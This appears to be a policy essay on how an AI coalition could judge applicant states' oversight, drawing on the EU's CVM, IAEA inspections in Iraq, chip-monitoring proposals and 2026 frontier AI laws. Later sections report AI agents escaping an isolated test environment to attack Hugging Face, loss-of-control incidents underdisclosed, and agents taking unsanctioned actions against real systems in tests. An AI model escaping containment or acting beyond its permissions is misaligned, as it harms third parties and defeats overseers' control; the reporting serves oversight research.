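If a country failed to meet the benchmarks, the Commission could take "safeguard measures". The only one it named in its decision was to let other member states stop recognising the country's court rulings, including its arrest warrants. This was a strange penalty for weak law enforcement, because it would have made it harder for Bulgaria to get suspects back from abroad. The accession treaty allowed such measures only for up to three years after entry (European Commission, 2007), so for most of the time it ran, the CVM had no sanction of its own. The Commission never used the measures to enforce the benchmarks, and Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, found that no report had even led to a concrete threat to do so.

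### Money and Schengen

The EU still controlled other things the two countries wanted. In 2008 Bulgaria lost €520 million in EU funds. The Commission froze €300 million in contracts because it suspected fraud, and Bulgaria lost another €220 million when the Commission didn't renew the accreditation of agencies that paid out the money. Sedelmeier and Lacatus stress that this was not a penalty for missing the benchmarks, since the EU can do the same to any member that misuses its funds. Vachudova and Spendzharova count it as part of the pressure to meet them, and Bulgarian ministers may not have seen much difference. The government made some of the legal changes the Commission wanted, but the Commission found few concrete results. In 2009 the government lost power to a party that had gained support from public anger about corruption.

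The larger prize was entry to the Schengen area, whose members normally don't check passports at their shared borders. In 2011 several member states blocked Bulgaria and Romania from joining until the CVM reports improved. Vachudova and Spendzharova argue that this gave the mechanism much of the force it had lacked, because voters in both countries cared about Schengen.

The European Commission said in *Commission closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) for Bulgaria and Romania* that it had never linked the CVM to Schengen accession and that both countries had met the Schengen conditions for 12 years. But each member state had a veto, and BNT News' *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023) reports that the Netherlands cited the CVM as one of its reasons for using its veto. The two countries became full Schengen members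 only in January 2025.

This informal link was a problem because a government that has met the published conditions and is still kept out can reasonably tell its voters that the rules don't matter. The CVM also applied to only two countries, although in Transparency International's 2011 corruption ranking, Greece was below Romania and Italy was only six places above it. Sedelmeier and Lacatus think both the Schengen link and the selective monitoring weakened the CVM's legitimacy, which was the main source of its influence.

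### Whether reforms lasted after entry

Most political scientists expected the EU's influence over a country to collapse once the country had joined. Before entry, a government weighs the drawbacks of a reform against the benefits of membership, and usually reforms. After entry, the EU can punish breaches of its law, but the penalties are weaker or harder to impose, and it had none for a general failure to fight corruption. In 2010 the political scientist Antoaneta Dimitrova asked whether the rules that new members had adopted to get in would remain "empty shells", which officials formally keep but do not use.

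Several studies of the CVM are about as negative. Sedelmeier and Lacatus cite Dimitrov and colleagues, who concluded that the mechanism legitimised token reforms, and Mendelski, who found that the EU had made Romanian courts more capable but hardly more impartial. Gateva noted in *Post-Accession Conditionality* that, more than three years after joining, neither country had resolved the remaining issues.

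Levitz and Pop-Eleches, however, compared governance indicators across countries in *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* and found no systematic sign that Bulgaria and Romania were abandoning their reforms, although progress slowed after entry. Vachudova and Spendzharova also saw relatively little backsliding, but added that this was not much of an achievement, given how bad the courts and high-level corruption had been when the two countries joined.

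Sedelmeier and Lacatus tried to measure compliance directly. They listed each specific demand about corruption in the CVM reports from 2007 to 2015 and scored the Commission's verdict on it from 0 (no progress, or cause for concern) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation), which gave them 600 observations. Romania consistently scored higher than Bulgaria and reached a high level by 2015. Bulgaria improved modestly, with more setbacks, and its scores in 2014 and 2015 were below some of its earlier ones.

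The scores measure how satisfied the Commission was, not how well the institutions worked. They also weight minor and major demands equally. But because the Commission judged both countries, the difference between their scores is harder to dismiss.

Sedelmeier and Lacatus attribute it to Romania's strong anti-corruption bodies, especially the National Anticorruption Directorate, whose prosecutors pursue senior officials, and the National Integrity Agency. Well-trained young officials used these bodies' powers, and when politicians tried to curb them, opponents of these attempts rallied around the CVM reports. Romania created the directorate's predecessor in 2002, while it was still negotiating to join. The best example of successful monitoring after entry therefore rests partly on an institution Romania had built before joining. Even in Romania, Sedelmeier and Lacatus found no clear evidence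 that corruption itself had fallen.

Romania's progress was also fragile. In January 2017 the European Commission thought it could soon end the monitoring. Over the next two years Romania reopened questions the Commission had considered settled, and in November 2018 the Commission added eight recommendations to its list. Romania then changed course again, and the Commission was satisfied by November 2022, according to its *Commission Decision repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023). If the Commission had ended the monitoring in early 2017, its reports would have stopped just before they were needed.

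In 2021, late in the CVM's existence, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened it by ruling that its benchmarks were legally binding on Romania and that Romanian judges could set aside national laws that conflicted with them. euinside's *The End of the CVM* credits the Court with turning the CVM into a powerful instrument for protecting the rule of law. By the time of the ruling, the Commission had stopped reporting on Bulgaria.

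### Closing the file

The Commission announced in October 2019 that Bulgaria had done enough, subject to some further commitments. The last of these was a procedure for holding the prosecutor general accountable, including for crimes. Bulgaria's parliament passed the law on 26 May 2023, and it took effect on 6 June. According to the European Commission's *Closing of the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2023), the Commission told the Council on 5 July that Bulgaria had addressed all its commitments. Bulgaria had promised an accountable judiciary before it joined, but the procedure was one month old when the Commission accepted it. Romania's case was similar. Its parliament adopted changes to the criminal codes on 28 June, the same day the president wrote to the Commission to report on progress. The Commission formally ended the mechanism on 15 September.

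The European Court of Auditors (2024) criticised this decision. It noted that the Commission had called for further reforms in both countries in its last reports, and that the Commission's 2023 rule-of-law reports still listed problems covered by the benchmarks. The auditors found that the EU had included some of the unfinished work in its pandemic recovery fund, which pays countries for reaching agreed milestones. They counted 13 rule-of-law milestones for Bulgaria and 16 for Romania. One Romanian target was to fill 85% of the prosecutors' posts at the National Anticorruption Directorate.

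In *The rule of law in the EU* (2024), the European Commission rejected the word "unresolved", replying that reforms had simply continued and that the newer instruments were already in force. The auditors worked from documents and did not examine the courts, so they could not show that the Commission was wrong about either country. But their doubts about its evidence seem justified, at least for the Bulgarian procedure. They recommended that the EU lift penalties only on the basis of solid, up-to-date information, and warned that releasing frozen money may be easier than freezing it.

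### How the EU changed the order

Croatia joined in 2013 without a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, and for later candidates the EU moved the hardest questions to the start of the talks. When negotiations with Montenegro opened in 2012, the EU introduced an "overall balance" clause, which lets the Council refuse to open or close any chapter if progress is poor on the two chapters that cover the courts, fundamental rights and security. Since 2020 the EU has grouped chapters into clusters. The cluster that includes the rule of law opens first and closes last, and a candidate must make sufficient progress on it before the EU opens the others. If a candidate slides back, the EU can pause the talks, reopen chapters it had provisionally closed, or cut funding.

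This keeps the EU's leverage in place for longer, but so far it has not produced much deep reform. The European Court of Auditors examined EU support for the six Western Balkan candidates from 2014 to 2020 and found that it had made institutions more efficient but had little overall impact on fundamental reforms. In Serbia, one project helped the courts clear almost a million old cases, while constitutional changes meant to make judges more independent stalled for years. The auditors mainly blamed a lack of political will, and considered the 2020 method too new to judge. They also warned that slow talks could weaken the EU's influence. Montenegro had provisionally closed only three chapters after about nine years, and membership may be too distant a reward to persuade a government facing an election next year.

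In late 2026 the EU was again working on what to do after entry. The Commission proposed new safeguards and more gradual integration before membership, in reviews that are not legally binding, according to The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). Talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers started in October, with Montenegro first in line (Euronews, *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro*, 2026). The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) describes an informal Commission document with draft legal texts. This time the EU is writing the clauses before it signs a treaty. But candidates will have no say on them, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). That could deprive the safeguards of some of the legitimacy that the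 CVM relied on.

### What to ask for, and when

Before an AI coalition admits a state or announces an entry date, it should ask for and see the evidence that is hardest to fake. This could be a year or two of completed reviews, including at least one in which the regulator made the country's leading developer change something. Romania's experience suggests putting particular effort into a strong, independent body, because the body's staff will still be there when the coalition's influence has declined. Opening access in stages would help keep the wait tolerable.

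Entry is the last good opportunity to write down penalties. The EU had to improvise with Schengen because the accession treaty contained nothing comparable. A coalition could state in the entry agreement that a new member gets access to the most capable models only after a further assessment, and list the conditions so that no existing member could add its own later. It could also set a test for ending the monitoring, such as two consecutive good reports based on actual cases. Existing members should accept the same monitoring, since oversight can weaken in any of them.

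Once a state joins, the coalition can use only the powers it has reserved, and the new member has a vote. The EU gained a general power to withhold money from members over the rule of law only in 2021. When it first used that power, against Hungary, the Commission proposed suspending 65% of the funding in three programmes, and the Council reduced this to 55%, or about €6.4 billion. The auditors noted that governments may discuss lifting such measures at the same time as decisions that need unanimity, which gives the penalised state a vote to trade. A coalition could avoid this by automatically pausing new access after a failed assessment, so that members would have to vote to restore access rather than to withdraw it.

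## Nuclear safeguards and Iraq before 1991

The European Commission could at least see the Bulgarian and Romanian courts it was judging. But the main objection to any test of a state's regime is that a government can keep good records of everything it declares and hide the rest. Iraq did this with its nuclear programme until 1991, while the IAEA inspected the country twice a year.

### The state's own accounts

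Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts the country's nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's template for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, divides the work between the state and the inspectors.

Paragraph 7 requires the state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material and controlling it. The IAEA verifies the system's findings and must make independent measurements, while taking "due account" of how well the system works. Paragraph 31 adds that the IAEA should make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Under paragraph 81(b), how often and how thoroughly inspectors visit a plant depends partly on the quality of the system, including whether the plant's operators are independent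 of it, how promptly the state reports, and whether the state's figures match the IAEA's own.

The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, explains why the agency cannot rely on a good national system alone. The state's system guards against diversion of material by operators, individuals or groups. The IAEA must also consider diversion by the state itself, and its responsibility for detecting this "cannot be transferred".

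Most national systems at the time checked only that operators could account for their nuclear material. A few continuously verified the accounts, and the IAEA was prepared to check those countries' stocks less often. If their standards slipped, it could return to full inspections. A coalition could likewise apply lighter checks to an AI regulator that tested developers' models than to one that only confirmed that each developer had a safety framework.

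### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and its record looked good. On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq, according to Hansard (1990), the British parliamentary record. When an MP asked the government to seek a report on the reliability of this inspection, the minister refused and expressed confidence in the IAEA's procedures (Hansard, 1990).

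After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. On 27 April 1991 Iraq listed 23 buildings at its Tuwaitha research centre and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a bomb, according to an IAEA text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) gives an insider's account of what followed. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the declared fuel, with Iraqi help. But bombing had destroyed the buildings at Tuwaitha, and someone had stripped them of equipment and scattered debris to cover the traces. Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than such a factory would.

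Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for enriching uranium. The second team tracked them to a military camp, but guards refused to let the team in, and the equipment was gone by the time Iraq relented. At another camp the team arrived unannounced. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

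On 7 July, facing the threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad, including a progress report on the design of a bomb. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for three days and nights for refusing to return the documents.

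*Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Milhollin, 1993) cites an estimate by two former UN inspectors that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a first bomb when it invaded Kuwait. Milhollin, who directed a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the IAEA's routine inspections would never have detected the programme.

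### Why the routine checks missed it

Iraq's secret programme relied largely on uranium that the IAEA had never recorded, so inspectors could count the declared fuel correctly and find nothing missing.

The inspectors also looked only where Iraq had told them to. The facilities they visited at Tuwaitha occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Under paragraph 76(c) of INFCIRC/153, routine inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points" within a plant. The state can reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany the rest, and it normally gets at least 24 hours' notice.

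The IAEA had a stronger power, the special inspection, which it rarely used. Paragraphs 73 and 77 of INFCIRC/153 allow special inspections of other places when the state's information is inadequate, but the state must agree to the extra access or the agency's board must settle the dispute. David Fischer, a former assistant director general, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the people who drafted INFCIRC/153 knew a state might build secret plants. They expected intelligence services to find these plants and the IAEA to follow up. In practice, the agency concentrated on accounting precisely for nuclear material at declared plants.

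INFCIRC/153 also skewed where inspectors went, because it sets the maximum inspection effort mostly by the type and amount of declared material. Milhollin complained that the agency spent most of its inspection money on Germany, Japan and Canada. An AI coalition that allocated inspections by the number of declared chips would similarly spend most of its time in the countries that hid the least.

Milhollin also blamed a conflict of interest. The IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it, and catching a country making bombs would suggest that others should never have sold it nuclear technology. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since the inspectors also lacked access and intelligence. But a coalition that both shared models with an applicant and judged its oversight would have a similar reason to find nothing wrong.

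The IAEA's records from 1991 show that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium even in declared facilities under safeguards. Iraq argued that the amount, only a few grams, was insignificant. According to Milhollin, a former IAEA inspector also used his experience to help Iraq outwit the agency. Any coalition whose assessors come from member governments, as FATF's do, runs a similar risk, because assessors learn how to prepare their own country for an assessment.

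### The Additional Protocol

In 1992 the IAEA reaffirmed that INFCIRC/153 had always covered undeclared material, and it then began a reform called Programme 93+2. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* explains that the agency's board considered some of the new measures within its existing powers. The rest went into a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. Each state has to accept it separately.

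A state with the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit places outside the declared plants to look for undeclared material and activities. If a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can conclude that *all* its nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but if it has only the older agreement, the IAEA normally draws that conclusion only about declared material.

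To reach the wider conclusion, the agency has to judge the state as a whole, which Fischer described as looking at the entire forest instead of individual trees. Inspectors check whether the state's declarations are consistent with trade data, satellite images and their own findings. The electricity supply at Tarmiya was the sort of mismatch they look for.

Even with the protocol, the IAEA still needed outside information and the consent of the inspected state. Fischer noted that a Russian satellite discovered South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test in 1977, and that American satellites revealed two undeclared facilities in North Korea. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the NPT, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA*. The IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that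 even the declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

### Counting chips instead of trusting regulators

One response to Iraq is for an AI coalition to count chips and inspect data centres itself. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a group of states led by the US and China halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Most of the draft is about checking compliance, because the two governments would not trust each other to keep the promise.

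Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Checks there could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of some computing jobs to confirm that the operator had described them truthfully. If another party suspected a hidden site, the two leading governments could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

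This would close part of the gap that Iraq used, because monitors could probably watch all of the few companies that can make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

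A weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would still have their own intelligence, but smaller members would depend on what these two governments chose to share. A coalition that adopts the method should not let a state vote on its own inspection.

### What outside checks leave to the regulator

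The usual reply is that outside checks cannot replace daily supervision of developers, because chip counts don't show how a developer tests its models or protects their weights. An inventory can reveal a theft of uranium because material is missing, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place.

Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to verify how people use existing models than whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they considered this tolerable because existing models did not seem able to speed up dangerous AI research substantially. Models have become much better at research since then, so this difficulty matters more now.

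Their plan also depends on national authorities. Each state would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers and punished those who did banned work. Domestic officials would find and move most of the smaller chip clusters, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could sabotage this from within. Their precedent for continuous monitoring is the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator stations at each of the country's commercial nuclear power plants.

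Iraq offers only limited support for direct verification, because the IAEA was already verifying directly. Its inspectors went to Tuwaitha and measured the fuel themselves. They missed the weapons programme because Iraq had supplied the list of places to check. A coalition that sent its own experts to an applicant's declared data centres could make the same mistake.

The division of work in INFCIRC/153 still seems the best starting point. The regulator would supervise developers every day, and the coalition would test a sample of the regulator's work and inspect more often where the regulator was weak. The coalition would also do its own searches for undeclared chips and data centres, however much it trusted the regulator.

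### What a second check is worth

Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 60% chance that an applicant's regime is real and a 40% chance that it exists only on paper. The coalition's review passes 90% of real regimes and 30% of paper ones. These figures are made up, since nobody has measured how often such reviews are wrong.

If 1,000 applicants like this one included 600 with real regimes and 400 with paper ones, the review would pass 540 of the real regimes and 120 of the paper ones. So 540 of the 660 that passed, or about 82%, would be real. A second review that was just as good and made its mistakes independently would pass 90% of those 540 and 30% of those 120.

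| Stage | Real regimes left | Paper regimes left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After one pass | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| After a second, independent pass | 486 | 36 | 93% |
| After a second pass based on the same documents | 540 | 120 | 82% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. A real regime is three times as likely as a paper one to pass, so each independent pass triples the odds that the regime is real, from 1.5 to 4.5 after the first and 13.5 after the second.

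The second gain disappears if both teams read the same documents, such as the statutes, the regulator's annual report and a few cases chosen by the government, and judge them in the same way. Every applicant that passed the first review, including the 120 paper regimes, will then pass the second, so the second review adds no information.

In practice, most cases would fall somewhere in between. If the second team read the same file but also interviewed a few developers, it might pass 95% of the remaining real regimes and 60% of the remaining paper ones. About 88% of the regimes that passed both checks would then be real.

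Iraq passed many inspections, but each one covered the same declared facilities. Ten passes therefore gave little more evidence than one about whether Iraq had a secret programme elsewhere.

A second check also rejects 54 more applicants with real regimes, so the coalition should look more closely at any applicant that fails before refusing it. About 7% of the regimes that pass two independent checks still exist only on paper, which is a lot if admission means handing over a model's weights.

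The coalition's second check should use evidence that the applicant's government did not produce, such as chip makers' sales records, the electricity use of large buildings, or interviews with former employees of the regulator or the developers.

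## What national AI laws and regulators can show an assessor in 2026

A coalition that began assessing applicants in December 2026 would find few regimes with a long record. Most laws on frontier models are less than two years old, and the most detailed ones apply in the EU and a few American states. These laws still show how much an assessor could learn from a statute, a regulator and published safety frameworks.

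### What the frontier laws have in common

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS covering events up to June 2026, compares nine sets of rules for frontier developers: six laws or bills from US states, the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, act against the risks it finds, and publish the framework, often with sensitive parts removed. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

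American and EU rules differ more in which harms they cover. The American laws and bills focus on catastrophes, defined by a high number of deaths (50 to 100, depending on the text) or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm. But the American texts do cover help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which are probably the harms a coalition would fear most from a shared model.

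The laws that passed require roughly what companies were already doing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. If every developer in an applicant's territory complies with such a law, the assessor learns little about the regulator, because the developers might have behaved the same way without a regulator.

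### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Unless the developer shows that its model is an exception, Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents.

Most of the detail on how companies can meet Article 55 of the EU AI Act is in a 2025 Code of Practice. Companies that choose to sign it write a safety and security framework, prepare a report on each model and share both with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European standards,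 and that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. A company that hasn't signed must still meet Article 55 but can choose how to show that it does.

The AI Office has strong powers on paper. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help the Office assess the risk of losing control of a model. But the Commission could not use its enforcement powers against general-purpose models until August 2026, so by December an assessor had only four months of enforcement to examine.

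Even a longer enforcement record will be hard to interpret. By the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no company based in the EU, including France's Mistral AI, had trained a model above 10^26 operations by July 2026. The models that most need checking are therefore mostly American. A European fine on an American developer would be weak evidence of how the regulator would treat Mistral, just as South Korea's privacy fines on Google and Meta are weak evidence of how it would treat its own companies.

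### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, respond when a model reaches one, protect unreleased weights, handle serious incidents, and manage risks from internal use of their models. They must also follow the framework, so the state can punish a company that breaks its own commitments.

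No official has to approve the framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Independent testing of the models is not required. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used one.

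The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but companies and others opposed it, and the governor signed a text without that requirement in December 2025. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will supervise them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has no enforcement to show yet. Illinois is stricter on one point, because its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation.

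The lawmakers behind these three laws do not think the laws are enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) asked the leading labs to agree on a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify independently. The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments were acting.

### Voluntary checks in Washington

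The federal checks that CSIS describes are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Few regulators have that kind of access. But an assessor would have to ask what happens if CAISI finds a serious problem and the company releases the model anyway. The June 2026 export ban is one precedent for stopping a model, but it relied on trade law and the government's discretion.

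The federal government has also tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined federal funding cuts for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws. A coalition assessing the United States would be in an odd position, because the binding rules on safety frameworks come from individual states and the national government that would sign the entry agreement wants to remove at least some of them.

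| Regime | Who supervises | Outside evaluation | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | Not compulsory under the Act | "Without undue delay"; staged deadlines in the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Office of Emergency Services (reports), attorney general (lawsuits) | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
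| New York, from 2027 | Office in the financial regulator | Optional | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal agreements | CAISI | By agreement | Not set by law | None |

### California's suit against OpenAI

Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. Nolan thought the case might become the first test of the law.

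Nine months later California sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July about 700 of the company's AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and filed the suit on 16 November.

The suit relies on two older kinds of law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance rules protect rights that a whole community shares. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company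 change its practices and give up the profits from them. Neither article mentions SB 53, although a breach of it might count as an "unlawful" practice.

The older laws are attractive for Bonta because a court can order a company to end a nuisance, while SB 53 mainly offers a fine. The Unfair Competition Law looks weaker as a source of fines, since at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, it takes 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

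No court has ruled on any of this yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

An assessor who looked only at AI statutes would miss this suit, yet it is better evidence that California will confront a leading local company than anything in the text of SB 53. But the suit came after the damage, and SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked.

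The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, someone assessing a country from published documents could have read everything the company published and learned of at most about a third of the incidents.

### Accepting another government's rules

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules if its requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then satisfies the state's, but breaking the federal rules also violates SB 53. California would therefore use the federal standard but keep its own power to penalise developers, and a coalition could do the same when it recognises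 a member's rules. The weakness is that the Office only has to compare the texts, not find out whether the federal agency reads the reports or acts on them.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies established abroad certify high-risk AI systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, for the EU market. The EU must have an agreement with the body's country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The article does not cover frontier models or let the Commission recognise a foreign regulator's supervision as a whole, so the Act has no counterpart to a data protection adequacy decision.

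### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Many applicants would come from countries without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in the EU and 19 other such jurisdictions, including Australia, Japan, Kenya and Taiwan. The sample includes six of the eight allies that Forethought would make founders of its project.

Five researchers reviewed the official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using AI to help extract the provisions. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. If a complete search found nothing in an area,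 the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence", to distinguish countries without a rule from countries that had not been searched properly.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The United Kingdom has 12 binding provisions, all in its online safety and criminal laws, and none puts a duty on the company that builds a model. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them binding. Of the six potential founders in the sample, only South Korea and Germany (through EU law) legally require developers to assess the risks of general-purpose models.

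These counts are a rough guide. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document, so a government that writes long guidance gets a higher count than one that writes a short statute. They warn that a high count indicates dense text rather than strong duties.

#### Evaluators without powers

The sample has 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. Ninety allow self-assessment, so the organisation that built or uses a system often judges it. Most provisions name a type of test but not the result that would count as failing. Only two provisions in the whole sample call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for instance in making a weapon.

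Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of one that cannot. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and in July 2026 it reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests, 19 times over ten runs. The Institute has skilled staff and is willing to publish awkward results, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

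Giving an oversight body legal powers is probably easier than finding it engineers. Until parliament acts, a coalition could ask the Institute for examples of developers delaying or changing a release because of its tests, because a company that cooperates only when the results are good could stop when its cooperation matters most.

#### Bans that nobody watches

The sample contains 127 prohibitions, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children or on certain kinds of surveillance. For 56% of them, the text mentions no way of detecting a breach. Of the rest, more than half leave detection to the company or agency subject to the ban. Only about eight prohibitions in the whole sample name an independent monitor.

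Absolute bans are the least likely to name a means of detection. Of 39 such bans, 27 name none, mostly because they are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Absolute bans are easy for a government to announce and for an assessor to check off, so the coalition should give these bans little credit unless the applicant can name the office that looks for breaches.

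#### Incidents that nobody has to report

A working duty to report incidents needs someone to receive the report, a definition of what triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Only 27 provisions in the sample impose or recommend reporting, and 19 of those set no consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

Only three provisions combine a deadline with a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. The EU's duty on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models carries fines but no fixed deadline, so it is not among the three. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents. California and New York, which the mapping excludes, are therefore ahead of most of America's allies on this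 point.

India's guidelines propose a national incident database where reports carry no threat of a penalty, to encourage companies to be open. Aviation authorities have long used similar schemes for safety reports, so a coalition shouldn't automatically fail a country for taking this approach. It could look at how many reports the database receives.

No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses. Near-miss reports would give a coalition more to judge by than disasters, which are rare.

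### Two ways of scoring countries

Schwab and colleagues did not grade anyone. Two other groups have designed schemes that do, and both include China and the United States.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. An evaluator lists a government's official AI documents on a fixed date and scores them against 25 criteria, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). The criteria fall into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic benefit. The total is a weighted average in which each category counts for 20% and the criteria within it count equally.

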